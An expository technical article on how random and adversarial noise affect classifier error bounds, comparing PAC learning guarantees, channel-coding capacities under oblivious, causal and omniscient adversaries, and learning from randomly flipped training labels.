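# Adversarial and Independent Noise in Classification: Error Bounds, Learning and Evaluation

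## Classifier error and the two kinds of noise

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. Statistical learning theory studies how such rules are learned from data and provides guarantees about how often they will be wrong. Noise is whatever corrupts the data, such as a mislabelled training example or a smudged image. Random noise affects each example independently of the rest of the data and of the classifier. Adversarial noise comes from an opponent who places errors to do the most harm within a stated limit on the amount of noise. Most of the familiar guarantees assume random noise or none, and they can fail badly when an opponent places the same amount of noise.

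### True error and error on a sample

A classifier h is a function from the set of possible inputs X to the labels {0, 1}. A data distribution D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The true error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a pair drawn from D, and its empirical error is the fraction of mistakes it makes on a sample of n pairs. The goal is a low true error, but only the empirical error can be computed, because D is unknown. The empirical error can be used to estimate the true error under the assumption that the pairs are drawn independently from the same D.

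PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, turns this into a definition of success. The learner receives n independent examples and must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is within ε of a stated target. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the definition needs ε because a finite sample may never contain some rare cases, and δ because the sample may happen to be unrepresentative.

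The model assumes very little about D, since the learner has to succeed whatever D is. But it does make the strong assumption that the training examples are drawn from the same D under which the classifier's error is measured. Servedio motivates this assumption with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rainforest, where what it learned may be useless.

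The target is the error of the best classifier in the class under consideration. It is zero in the realizable setting, where some classifier in the class has zero error, but may be higher in the agnostic setting, where such a classifier may not exist.

### Thresholds on a line

As a simple example of the theory, let the inputs be real numbers, such as the level of some substance in a blood sample, and let the class contain every rule of the form "label 1 if x < a, otherwise label 0". Suppose one of these rules, with threshold a\*, labels every input correctly. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the classifier from the class with the fewest mistakes on the training sample. Here it returns some threshold between the largest example with label 1 and the smallest example with label 0.

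We can bound the learned threshold's error using two strips, one just to the left of a\* and one just to the right, each with probability ε under D. (If D puts less than ε on one side, a threshold on that side has error below ε anyway.) If the sample contains a point in each strip, the learned threshold lies inside one of them. It errs only on inputs between itself and a\*, so its error is at most ε. One example misses the left strip with probability 1 − ε, and n independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The same bound holds for the right strip, so the total probability of failure is at most 2e^(−εn), which drops to δ once n reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, 369 examples are enough.

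The argument uses independence only once, to multiply n copies of 1 − ε. An opponent who could remove the few examples nearest to a\* would invalidate that step, however large the sample.

The class of thresholds is infinite, so a bound based on the number of its members would be useless. A bound can instead use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size d of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so d = 1. On n distinct points, thresholds produce only n + 1 of the 2^n possible labellings. For a general class, Sauer's lemma caps the number of labellings at (en/d)^d once n is at least d. This cap grows polynomially in n, so a modest sample is enough to distinguish the candidates. A class with infinite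 VC dimension is not PAC learnable.

Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, set out the resulting sample sizes for data that nobody has tampered with:

- of order (d + log 1/δ)/ε when some classifier in the class is perfect;
- of order (d + log 1/δ)/ε² when none is.

ERM achieves the agnostic rate. In the realizable setting, it needs an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term for some classes. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) proved an upper bound without this factor for a different algorithm, which settled a long-standing open problem.

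Cutting the permitted error ε from 10% to 1% requires ten times as much data in the realizable setting, where the sample size grows as 1/ε, and a hundred times as much in the agnostic setting, where it grows as 1/ε². When a perfect classifier exists, the learner can rule out a candidate after a single mistake. If there is no perfect classifier, every candidate makes mistakes, so the learner has to distinguish between similar error rates, such as 30% and 31%. This is like telling apart two coins whose biases differ by ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

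The number of examples a learner needs can grow as 1/ε² even without label noise, if the class does not contain the true function. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study labels that follow a fixed function, which may lie outside the class. They recount an earlier result that the 1/ε² rate remains whenever the class has infinite diameter, meaning that its classifiers can disagree with one another on arbitrarily many points, as thresholds on the real line can. For a class of finite diameter K and fixed VC dimension, they prove an upper bound that grows only as K^(1/3)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

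### Hoeffding's bound for a held-out test

The sample sizes above have to cover every classifier in the class at once. Someone who already has a finished classifier can do better by testing it on fresh examples. Let p be its true error and p̂ its error on n test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The bound does not depend on the VC dimension or on how the classifier was produced. With n = 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. A classifier that makes 500 mistakes on the test therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.84 million examples. If 1,000 classifiers are all fixed before being tested on the same 10,000 examples, the margin that holds for all of them at once is about 2.3 percentage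 points, compared with 1.36 for a single classifier.

The proof is short, and it uses independence in two places.

1. Let Z_i equal 1 if the classifier gets test example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Each Z_i has mean p. *This needs the classifier to be independent of the test set*, and it needs the test examples to come from the D on which p is defined. A classifier that had memorised the 10,000 test examples would score zero whatever its true error.
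2. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that the number of mistakes exceeds np by at least nt. The bound is e^(−snt) times the expected value of e^(s·Σ(Z_i − p)). This step holds with or without independence.
3. That expected value splits into a product of n separate expected values, one for each example. *This needs the test examples to be independent of one another.* If all 10,000 were copies of a single example, the test would be worth one example.
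4. Because each Z_i lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most e^(s²/8). Setting s = 4t gives e^(−2nt²), and the same argument for too few mistakes doubles it.

These steps still work under random noise. If each test label flips independently with probability η, the Z_i are still independent, and the bound holds for the error against the noisy labels, which is η + p(1 − 2η). A tester who knows η can solve for p. Suppose instead that an opponent sees the classifier's answers and then flips 100 of the 10,000 labels. The opponent can raise the measured error by one percentage point by flipping labels the classifier got right, or lower it by the same amount by flipping labels it got wrong. The tester has no formula to correct for this, because the opponent chose the direction of the shift.

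### Where noise enters and who places it

Noise can enter at three points. It can corrupt the training data, so that the learner works from wrong labels or invented examples. It can alter the test input after training. Or it can act on the source that produces both, which changes D.

The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers the first two. It separates poisoning attacks, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, from evasion attacks, in which an adversary modifies inputs to a deployed model. For the source, Filmus and colleagues give the example of a university that publishes its admission rule. Applicants retake exams or pay for tutoring to meet the rule, so the population it judges is no longer the one it was built on. The assumption of a fixed D fails because applicants respond to the classifier, even if none of them is malicious.

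At each of these points three settings describe an adversary.

The **budget** is how much the adversary may change. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) express it through a cost function, which assigns a number to turning any example into any other. The average cost over the sample may not exceed 1. If every change has cost 1/η, the adversary can alter at most a fraction η of the examples. An infinite cost rules a change out, so for an adversary who may corrupt labels but not inputs, flipping a label has cost 1/η and changing an input has infinite cost. The budget can also be random. In the malicious noise model that Servedio describes, each example has probability η of being one the adversary may replace. For test inputs, the budget is usually a limit on how far each input may move.

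**Knowledge.** An adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing how to corrupt it, while an oblivious adversary does not. Adversaries also differ in what they know about the classifier. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker may be able to do no more than send queries and read the answers, with gray-box attacks in between.

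**Timing.** The adversary may commit to an attack before the sample is drawn, act between sampling and training, act after training, or act again after every retraining. Timing limits knowledge, since the adversary cannot react to a sample that has not been drawn. Timing and knowledge are still separate settings, because a black-box attacker acts after training and may know almost nothing.

A majority vote shows how much these settings matter. Suppose that 101 people each label the same 1,000 items, which gives 101,000 labels, and that every label would be correct but for noise. For each item the majority label wins, so an item comes out wrong only if at least 51 of its labels flip. (Sending a bit 101 times down a noisy channel works the same way, though far below the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible.)

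Suppose 1,000 items each start with 101 correct labels, and a majority vote decides each item. If each label flips independently with probability 0.2, about 20,200 labels flip in all. By Hoeffding's bound, the vote on a given item fails with probability at most e^(−2·101·0.3²), or roughly 1.3 in 100 million, so all 1,000 items almost certainly come out right. An opponent who can choose which 20,200 labels to flip can flip 51 on each of 396 items, and all 396 come out wrong.

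More labels per item help only against random flips. At a flip rate of 0.4, the bound is 13% with 101 labels per item and about two in a billion with 1,001. Enough labels will make the bound small at any flip rate below one half. An opponent who can flip 40% of the labels ruins 792 items when each has 101 labels, and 799 when each has 1,001. In general, the opponent ruins a share of the items close to 2η, however many labels each item has. This share is an error floor, meaning an error that more data does not remove.

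The opponent's success depends on all three settings. If the total stays at 20,200 flips but no item can receive more than 50, the vote never fails. If there is no such cap but the opponent can't see which label belongs to which item, it must choose positions blindly, and the flips spread out much as random ones would. Hoeffding's bound, which also covers draws without replacement, again limits the chance of a wrong vote to 1.3 in 100 million per item. Timing matters when someone needs only one item. If that person picks it at random after the opponent has made all 20,200 flips without either restriction, its label is wrong with probability 39.6%. If the opponent sees the pick first, 51 flips make the label wrong for certain.

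## Random and adversarial errors on a communication channel

The majority vote over 101 copies of a label is a simple error-correcting code, and coding theory gave the first exact account of the gap between random and chosen errors. In the basic setting, a sender picks one of M messages and transmits its codeword, a string of n bits that the sender and receiver agreed on in advance. Some of the bits flip on the way. The receiver's decoder must then identify the message, so it is a classifier whose inputs are the 2^n strings that could arrive and whose labels are the M messages.

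A code's rate is R = (log₂ M)/n, the number of message bits per transmitted bit. Repeating one bit 101 times gives a rate of 1/101. The Hamming distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code's minimum distance is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. In this section, p is the fraction of transmitted bits that flip. The highest rate that allows reliable decoding depends on p and on whether the flips are random or chosen by an adversary. *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) traces the random version to Claude Shannon's work in 1948 and the adversarial version to Richard Hamming's in 1950.

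### Random flips

The binary symmetric channel flips each bit independently with probability p. Its capacity is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy function. At p = 0.1 the capacity is about 0.531.

The standard argument for this figure picks the codewords at random. In a long transmission the number of flips is almost certainly close to pn, and there are roughly 2^(nH(p)) ways to place that many flips. The decoder looks for a codeword about pn flips away from the received word, which is where the right one lies. Any other codeword is a random string unrelated to the received word, so it lies that close with probability only about 2^(−n(1−H(p))). With 2^(nR) codewords, the chance that some wrong one lies that close is at most about 2^(−n(1−H(p)−R)), which goes to zero as n grows, provided R is below 1 − H(p).

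With flip probability p = 0.1, code rate R = 0.5 and block length n = 100,000, the channel flips about 10,000 bits, and the chance of more than 10,500 flips is about one in ten million. If the decoder searches within 10,500 flips of the received word, the chance that it finds a wrong codeword is around 2^(−1,500). Nearly all the risk of a decoding error therefore comes from the channel flipping more than 10,500 bits.

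A counting argument gives the limit in the other direction. Each codeword needs its own set of about 2^(nH(p)) received words, and there are only 2^n in total. Alrabiah and Guruswami recall that above capacity, the probability of a decoding error tends to one for every code.

This argument requires only that most error patterns leave the received word far from every wrong codeword. It does not guarantee that every pair of codewords is far apart. Some error patterns do bring the received word close to a wrong codeword, but random noise almost never produces them.

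### An opponent who sees the whole codeword

Now suppose an opponent reads the codeword and then flips up to pn bits of its choice. If another codeword lies within distance 2pn, the opponent can flip half of the positions where the two differ. The received word is then within pn flips of both codewords, and the receiver cannot tell which one was sent. Correcting every pattern of up to pn flips therefore requires a minimum distance above 2pn between codewords. That distance is also sufficient, because the codeword nearest to the received word is then always the one sent.

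The same code can behave very differently under the two kinds of noise. A code is linear if the bitwise sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. A random linear code of rate 1/2 typically has a minimum distance of about 0.11n, and it corrects random flips at any rate below about 11%. An opponent needs to flip only about 5.5% of the bits to reach a point halfway between two codewords.

In the 1950s, Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov gave a lower bound on the largest possible rate of a code whose minimum distance exceeds 2pn. A greedy construction picks any word as a codeword, crosses out every word within distance 2pn of it, and repeats with the remaining words until none are left. For p below 1/4, each pick crosses out at most 2^(nH(2p)) words, so the process yields at least 2^(n(1−H(2p))) codewords. The rate is therefore at least 1 − H(2p), which is 0.278 at p = 0.1. Later work, most recently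 *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026), has increased the number of codewords by a factor of order n, but this adds only about (log₂ n)/n to the rate, which tends to zero as n grows.

The Plotkin bound shows that the rate must reach zero at p = 1/4 when the errors are adversarial. Mazumdar (2014), in *On the Capacity of Memoryless Adversary*, gives a short proof of the averaging step. If the M codewords are the rows of a table, a column with k ones contributes 2k(M − k) ordered pairs of rows that differ in that column, which is at most M²/2. Two codewords picked at random, possibly the same one twice, therefore differ in at most n/2 positions on average. Leaving out the identical pairs raises this average to at most (n/2)·M/(M − 1), and the minimum distance cannot exceed the average. At p = 0.26, the minimum distance must exceed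 0.52n, so a code of any length can have at most 25 codewords. At p = 1/4, it can have at most n + 1, so the rate still tends to zero. With random flips, the capacity at p = 1/4 is 0.189.

For smaller p the best upper bounds come from linear programming. Philippe Delsarte showed in 1973 that the numbers of pairs of codewords at each distance must satisfy a family of linear inequalities. One can then maximise the size of a code subject to these inequalities and to the absence of any pair at distance 2pn or less. Robert McEliece, Eugene Rodemich, Howard Rumsey and Lloyd Welch (MRRW) used this method in 1977 to prove that

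R ≤ H(1/2 − √(2p(1 − 2p))).

At p = 0.1 the right-hand side is H(0.1), or 0.469. So if an opponent may flip any 10% of the bits, the highest reliable rate is between 0.28 and 0.47, compared with 0.53 when each bit is flipped at random with probability 10%.

Nobody knows the exact adversarial value. A second, slightly stronger MRRW bound, 0.461 at p = 0.1, was the best available for almost five decades. Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, describes two concurrent works that improved on both bounds in August 2026. One is by Alrabiah and Guruswami. OpenAI, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, credits the other to an internal version of its Astra model, which also wrote the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The gains are small, though Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026) extended them in *The Honeycomb Framework for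 Code Bounds*. They computed a value of about 0.459 at p = 0.1 but don't certify the numerical optimisation behind it. For codes of 1,000 bits, the known range for the maximum number of codewords still runs from roughly 2^278 to roughly 2^459.

*The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π* (2026) gives evidence that the linear-programming method cannot prove an upper bound below about 0.182n on the minimum distance of codes of rate 1/2. The greedy construction reaches 0.110n at the same rate, so a sharper analysis of the same linear program would still leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

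Alrabiah and Guruswami used random noise to prove their bound. Suppose a code has minimum distance at least 2pn, and a sender transmits a random codeword through a noisy channel. The receiver guesses the codeword by sampling from the probabilities of the codewords given the channel's output. If each bit of the guess is wrong with probability below 2p, the guess differs from the true codeword in fewer than 2pn positions on average. But a wrong codeword differs in at least 2pn positions, so the guess must be right with some constant probability. That is impossible at rates above the channel's capacity, so the capacity limits the rate of the code.

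A channel that erases just under a fraction 4p of the bits meets the condition, because a guess at an erased bit is wrong at most half the time. Its capacity gives R ≤ 1 − 4p, a version of the Plotkin bound. The MRRW bounds and the new improvements come from channels with quantum outputs.

### List decoding and shared secrets

The midpoint attack leaves the receiver with two candidates. This is acceptable in list decoding, where the decoder returns a short list of messages and succeeds if the right one is on it. Under this weaker requirement, the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing which bits to flip. Alrabiah and Guruswami recall that for every rate below 1 − H(p), there are codes whose lists stay below a fixed length no matter which pn bits are flipped. Above that rate, the lists must grow exponentially with n.

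A random code again shows why. Fix a received word and a set of L + 1 messages. Their codewords all lie within pn of that word with probability of about 2^(−n(L+1)(1−H(p))). There are 2^n received words and at most 2^(nR(L+1)) sets of messages, so the chance that any list exceeds L is small once (L + 1)(1 − H(p) − R) is greater than 1. At p = 0.1 and R = 0.5, lists of 32 messages are enough. The receiver still needs some further information to pick the right message from the list. (List-decodable codes come up again in a lower bound on learning from corrupted data.)

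If the sender and receiver share a secret, they can recover the whole loss and still decode to a single message. Before transmission they draw a random permutation of the n positions and a random mask of n bits. The sender permutes the codeword and then flips the bits that the mask marks, so the opponent sees a uniformly random string whatever the message was. The receiver undoes both steps after the opponent has acted, which puts the opponent's pn flips in uniformly random positions of the original codeword. A code designed for random noise corrects them.

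Both parts of the secret are needed, because with the permutation alone the opponent could still see which transmitted bits are ones and flip only those. The secret must also stay hidden until the opponent has finished flipping bits, since an opponent who knows it can undo the permutation and aim for a midpoint.

For n = 1,000, a fully random permutation takes about 8,530 bits to specify and the mask another 1,000, far more than the message itself. But Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries*, cite a result that on the order of log n shared random bits are enough to reach 1 − H(p), even against an opponent who reads the whole codeword.

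The sender and receiver need no shared secret against an oblivious opponent, who knows the code but sees none of the transmitted codeword. Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, report that the capacity against such an opponent is 1 − H(p), the same as with random flips. Any fixed pattern of flips moves some codewords close to their neighbours and leaves others safe. With a well-chosen code, every allowed pattern causes decoding errors for only a vanishing share of the messages, and an oblivious opponent cannot match the pattern to the message.

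This guarantee is an average over messages. If every message must get through with high probability and each has just one codeword, the opponent can commit in advance to the error pattern that ruins one particular message, so the code again needs a minimum distance above 2pn. Chen and colleagues note that the sender can avoid this requirement by keeping several codewords for each message and choosing among them at random. Then, for any message, no fixed pattern is bad for most of its codewords, and the receiver doesn't need to know the sender's random choice in advance.

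### An opponent who sees only past and present bits

The causal opponent falls between the oblivious opponent and the one who reads the whole codeword first. It sees each bit as the sender transmits it and must decide at once whether to flip it. At the start it does not know which codeword is being sent, so it cannot plan its flips to reach the nearest other codeword. It can still force the rate to zero when p ≥ 1/4.

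In this attack, the opponent draws a random codeword x′ from the code before transmission. At each position where the sender's codeword x differs from x′, the opponent flips the bit independently with probability 1/2. It leaves all other bits alone. The received word therefore matches both codewords wherever they agree, and is equally likely to match either one at each position where they differ. It would have the same distribution if the sender had transmitted x′ and the opponent had drawn x, so the decoder can only guess between the two.

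x and x′ differ in at most n/2 positions on average, by Plotkin's averaging step. The attack flips half of those positions, so it needs at most n/4 flips on average. For any p above 1/4, the adversary can therefore complete the attack within its limit of pn flips in a constant fraction of cases, which makes reliable communication impossible.

If the opponent can flip less than 1/4 of the bits, it cannot do this for the whole transmission. Dey and colleagues describe an attack called "babble-and-push" that needs fewer flips. For the first part of the transmission, the opponent flips bits at random, so that many codewords remain consistent with what the receiver has seen. It then picks one of these codewords at random and uses its remaining flips to push the received word towards it, tossing a coin to decide whether to flip each bit where the sent codeword differs from the chosen one.

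Let q be the fraction of the n bits that the opponent flips while babbling. That leaves (p − q)n flips for the push. Since a push over m bits costs about m/4 flips, the opponent can push over the last 4(p − q)n bits. The babble takes up the rest, a fraction α = 1 − 4(p − q) of the transmission, and within it the flip rate is q/α. If the code's rate exceeds what a binary symmetric channel could carry over those first αn bits, the receiver cannot settle on one codeword before the push begins. The opponent picks the q that lowers this limit the most, so the capacity is at most

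C(p) = min over 0 ≤ q ≤ p of α(1 − H(q/α)).

At p = 0.1 with 1,000 bits, the best attack flips about 71 of the first 884 bits at random and saves 29 flips for the last 116.

Chen and colleagues proved that this limit is also achievable, so C(p) is the exact capacity. Their code divides the transmission into chunks, and the sender makes fresh random choices for each. The receiver uses the first part of the received word to produce a short list of messages, and the second part to eliminate all but one. The opponent does not know the random choices for the second part while it is attacking the first. The receiver does not know how the opponent divided its flips over time, so it tries one split after another until decoding succeeds.

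Dey and colleagues show that for p below about 0.0804, the best choice is q = p, which means babbling throughout, and the capacity is the same as for random flips. Above that point the formula is a straight line, about 0.879(1 − 4p), which reaches zero at p = 1/4. The table below compares the three cases. The upper figures in its last column follow the computations of Gay and colleagues.

| p | Random flips or oblivious opponent | Opponent sees past and present bits | Opponent sees the whole codeword |
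|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.531 to 0.693 |
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.278 to 0.459 |
| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.352 | 0.119 to 0.248 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.176 | 0.029 to 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.1, the causal opponent lowers the rate by less than 1%, while an opponent who sees the whole codeword lowers it by at least 13%. Most of the harm at this noise level therefore depends on knowing later bits. As p approaches 1/4, that knowledge adds less harm in absolute terms, because the causal opponent can bring the rate close to zero without it.

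The push requires the opponent to see each bit as it is sent, in order to compare it with the target's. Chen and colleagues report that even a delay of a small constant fraction of the codeword restores the capacity to 1 − H(p). Letting the opponent see a short way ahead lowers the capacity only slightly below C(p).

Capacity also depends on the size of the alphabet. In *The Capacity of Online (Causal) q-ary Error-Erasure Channels*, Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2016) found the exact capacity for alphabets of any size and any mixture of errors and erasures, where an erasure is a symbol that arrives blank. For binary erasures alone, the capacity is 1 − 2p against a causal opponent and 1 − p under random noise. They also cite the result that when the alphabet is much larger than n, a causal opponent who changes symbols leaves the same capacity, 1 − 2p, as one who sees everything. Not seeing the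 future therefore limits an opponent most when the alphabet is small, as with bits.

### An opponent with limited computing power

Limiting the opponent's computing power does not help much by itself, because the push attack is simple. Once the opponent has a target codeword, it only compares one bit at a time and tosses coins. Mazumdar notes that an opponent with just enough memory to count its flips can force the rate to zero for every p above 1/4. If the limit on flips only has to hold on average, the opponent does not even need to count them.

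A memoryless opponent that must stay within the budget with high probability can still do more harm than random noise. At p = 0.3, Mazumdar's upper bound on the rate is 0.114, compared with a capacity of 0.119 for random flips. Mazumdar left open whether that bound is tight.

Limiting the opponent's computation helps once the sender has a key that the opponent lacks. The sender can attach a digital signature to each message and encode the two together with a list-decodable code. The receiver decodes to a short list and keeps the entry whose signature is valid. The push attack fails because an opponent who cannot forge signatures has no validly signed codeword to push towards. The sender should also number the messages so that the opponent cannot reuse an old one. The signature has a fixed length, so the rate still approaches 1 − H(p) for long messages. The receiver needs only a public key.

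If the sender and receiver do share a secret, it can be short when the opponent has limited computing power. They can use a pseudorandom generator to expand a short random seed into the full permutation and mask. If the decoder runs efficiently, any such opponent who did better against this scheme than against truly random choices could be used to efficiently distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which a good generator rules out.

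### Arbitrarily varying channels

David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian introduced the arbitrarily varying channel in 1960, a model that includes all of these cases. Each symbol passes through one of several possible channels, and the choice can change from symbol to symbol without following any probability law. For bits, one channel leaves the bit unchanged and the other flips it, and at most pn bits can be flipped.

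Besides the budget, one must specify what the opponent sees before choosing the errors, what randomness the sender and receiver have, and whether decoding must work for every message or only for most. Each choice can change the capacity, as the binary examples show. Research on *causal* versions of the model is more recent. *The Capacity of Causal Adversarial Channels* (2022) describes the babble-and-push attack for a much broader class of channels than those that flip bits.

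### From decoders to classifiers

The budget has a counterpart in classification. If two inputs with different labels are close enough for an opponent to turn both into the same altered input, no deterministic classifier can label that altered input correctly in both cases. This is the same midpoint argument, and it holds regardless of how much data the classifier was trained on.

What the adversary knows matters in classification too, as it does on a channel. A guarantee for random noise may still hold against an adversary who knows the classifier but can't see the particular example, and fail against one who can. True error is ordinarily defined as an average over inputs, much like the average over messages that makes the oblivious adversary harmless. Requiring every input to be safe is a stronger condition, and the code examples suggest that it can be much harder to meet.

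Secret randomness carries over only partly to classification. The permutation and mask work because the sender applies them before the opponent acts, but nobody encodes an email for a spam filter before a spammer edits it. A classifier can still make its own random choices when it gives its answer, as the randomised classifiers in the work on corrupted training data do.

Coding differs from classification mainly in that a code designer chooses the codewords. The designer can move them further apart, which lowers the rate, until the opponent's budget is too small to cause a decoding error. A learner cannot move the classes, and if two of them lie close together, no algorithm will separate them. The learner also has to infer the classes from examples that may themselves be corrupt, whereas the receiver knows the code.

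In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 101 labels each, an opponent with 20,200 flips made 396 items come out wrong, because each item relied only on its own 101 labels. A designer who knew the 1,000 correct labels could prevent this by encoding them jointly in the same 101,000 bits. At p = 0.2, the greedy construction provides more than 2^2,900 codewords of that length, far more than the 2^1,000 required, and the receiver would recover every item whichever 20,200 bits the opponent flipped. The 101 people cannot do this, because none of them knows all the correct labels in advance and each can only give an opinion about one item at a time.

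## Training labels flipped at random

A majority vote needs many labels for each item, but a learner usually gets only one per example. The learner can still tolerate wrong labels because it has to fit all the examples with one classifier from a limited class.

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the standard model, random classification noise, in 1988. A target classifier f gives each input its correct label, and each label then flips independently with probability η < 1/2, while the inputs stay unchanged. The learner trains on the noisy labels but must predict the correct ones. Below, true error is measured against the correct labels and noisy error against the noisy ones.

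### The ranking of classifiers

A classifier with true error e disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label did not flip, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the classifier is right and the label did flip, which has probability η(1 − e). Adding the two gives

noisy error = η + (1 − 2η)e.

This is the formula that let a tester correct for random flips in a test set. It matters for training because noisy error rises with e for every η below 1/2. At η = 0.2, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 10% have noisy errors of 23% and 26%. At η = 0.4 the figures are 41% and 42%, so the better classifier still has the lower noisy error, but by only one percentage point. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that the ranking holds even when no classifier in the class is perfect. Given enough data, ERM on noisy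 labels therefore does as well as ERM on clean ones, and random flips create no error floor.

### The price in data

Random flips shrink every gap between two classifiers by a factor of 1 − 2η, and smaller gaps take more data to detect. Suppose the class has N members, including f. The noisy error of f is η, while any classifier with true error of at least ε has a noisy error of at least η + (1 − 2η)ε. If the sample measures every noisy error to within half of that gap, ERM cannot pick a bad classifier. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the N classifiers, shows that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ once

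n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is about 2.8 at η = 0.2 and 25 at η = 0.4. With 1,000 classifiers, ε = 5% and 95% confidence, the bound is about 8,500 examples without noise, 23,500 at η = 0.2 and 212,000 at η = 0.4.

These totals are far too pessimistic, because the argument measures each classifier separately. A direct comparison between f and a bad classifier h does better. The two differ only on the inputs that h gets wrong, and every other example counts equally for both. On an input that h gets wrong, the label agrees with f with probability 1 − η and with h with probability η. A Chernoff bound on the difference between their mistake counts shows that

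n ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))

examples are enough. In the same example, this comes to about 200 without noise, 1,000 at η = 0.2 and 9,800 at η = 0.4. Diochnos credits Laird with a bound that likewise grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

Noise still multiplies the number of training examples needed by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2η)². No algorithm can avoid this factor, because on inputs where two candidates differ, the learner has to tell apart two coins whose biases differ by 1 − 2η. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln N.

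ERM doesn't use η, but the learner needs an upper bound on η to know how much data to collect. Angluin and Laird's procedure finds one by guessing 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, each time halving the distance to 1/2 and drawing a larger sample. It stops when some classifier's measured noisy error is clearly below the guess. At η = 0.4 it will almost certainly stop at 7/16 or at the next guess, 15/32. The procedure assumes that the class contains f, whose noisy error is exactly η. Otherwise the lowest noisy error would combine the noise with the best classifier's mistakes.

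### Statistical queries

Even with enough data, a computer may be unable to find the best classifier quickly. One example is the class of conjunctions, rules that output 1 when every feature on some list is present. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements on an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, so ERM is probably infeasible for large problems of this kind.

Without noise, the learner can use an easier method. It starts with a list of all the features and deletes any feature that is absent from a positive example. A single negative example mislabelled as positive can make it delete features that belong on the list. A safer learner would delete a feature only if it is absent from examples labelled positive more often than flips could explain.

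Michael Kearns turned this idea into a general method, the statistical-query model. As Servedio describes it, the learner submits a 0/1-valued function φ(x, y) and a tolerance τ. It receives the average of φ over correctly labelled examples, accurate to within τ, but never sees individual examples. With clean data, answering a query takes on the order of 1/τ² examples.

Someone with noisy data can answer it too. Let A be the average of φ(x, y) over correct labels, and let S be the average of φ(x, 0) + φ(x, 1), which requires no labels at all. The average over noisy labels is (1 − η)A + η(S − A), so

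A = (noisy average − ηS) / (1 − 2η).

Suppose a feature is absent from 30% of inputs and η = 0.2. The query measures how often the feature is absent while the label is 1. If the feature belongs on the list, A is zero and the noisy average is 6%, all of it due to flips. A noisy average of 9% would give A = 5%, and the learner could safely delete the feature. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies sampling error, so the number of examples needed again includes the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². A learner that does not know η can try a fine grid of guesses and keep the classifier that disagrees least often with fresh noisy data, since the ranking identity makes that comparison valid.

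Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable under random noise at any rate below 1/2. Most known PAC algorithms have a statistical-query version. The main exception is the algorithm for parities, which are functions that label a string of bits by whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Each example gives a linear equation, and without noise, Gaussian elimination recovers the subset. Flipped labels make some of the equations wrong, so elimination fails, and Kearns showed that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn parities.

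The difficulty of learning parities is entirely computational. On uniformly random inputs, every incorrect parity is wrong on half of them, so by the bound above, about 7,000 examples at η = 0.2 are enough to determine which of the 2^1,000 parities on 1,000 bits is correct. But nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Servedio notes that the problem is closely related to decoding random linear codes, which can also correct random flips in principle.

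### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

Many learning methods do not count mistakes directly. They compute a real-valued score s for each input, predict the sign of s, and minimise the average of a loss function ℓ(s, y). (Labels are +1 and −1 from here on.) A learner that knows η can replace the loss with

ℓ̃(s, y) = [(1 − η)ℓ(s, y) − ηℓ(s, −y)] / (1 − 2η).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flip, equals the original loss on the correct label. If the original loss counts mistakes and η = 0.2, the corrected loss is 4/3 when the classifier disagrees with the observed label and −1/3 when it agrees. A perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the observed labels on average, so its expected corrected loss is 0.2 · 4/3 − 0.8 · 1/3 = 0, the same as its loss on the correct labels.

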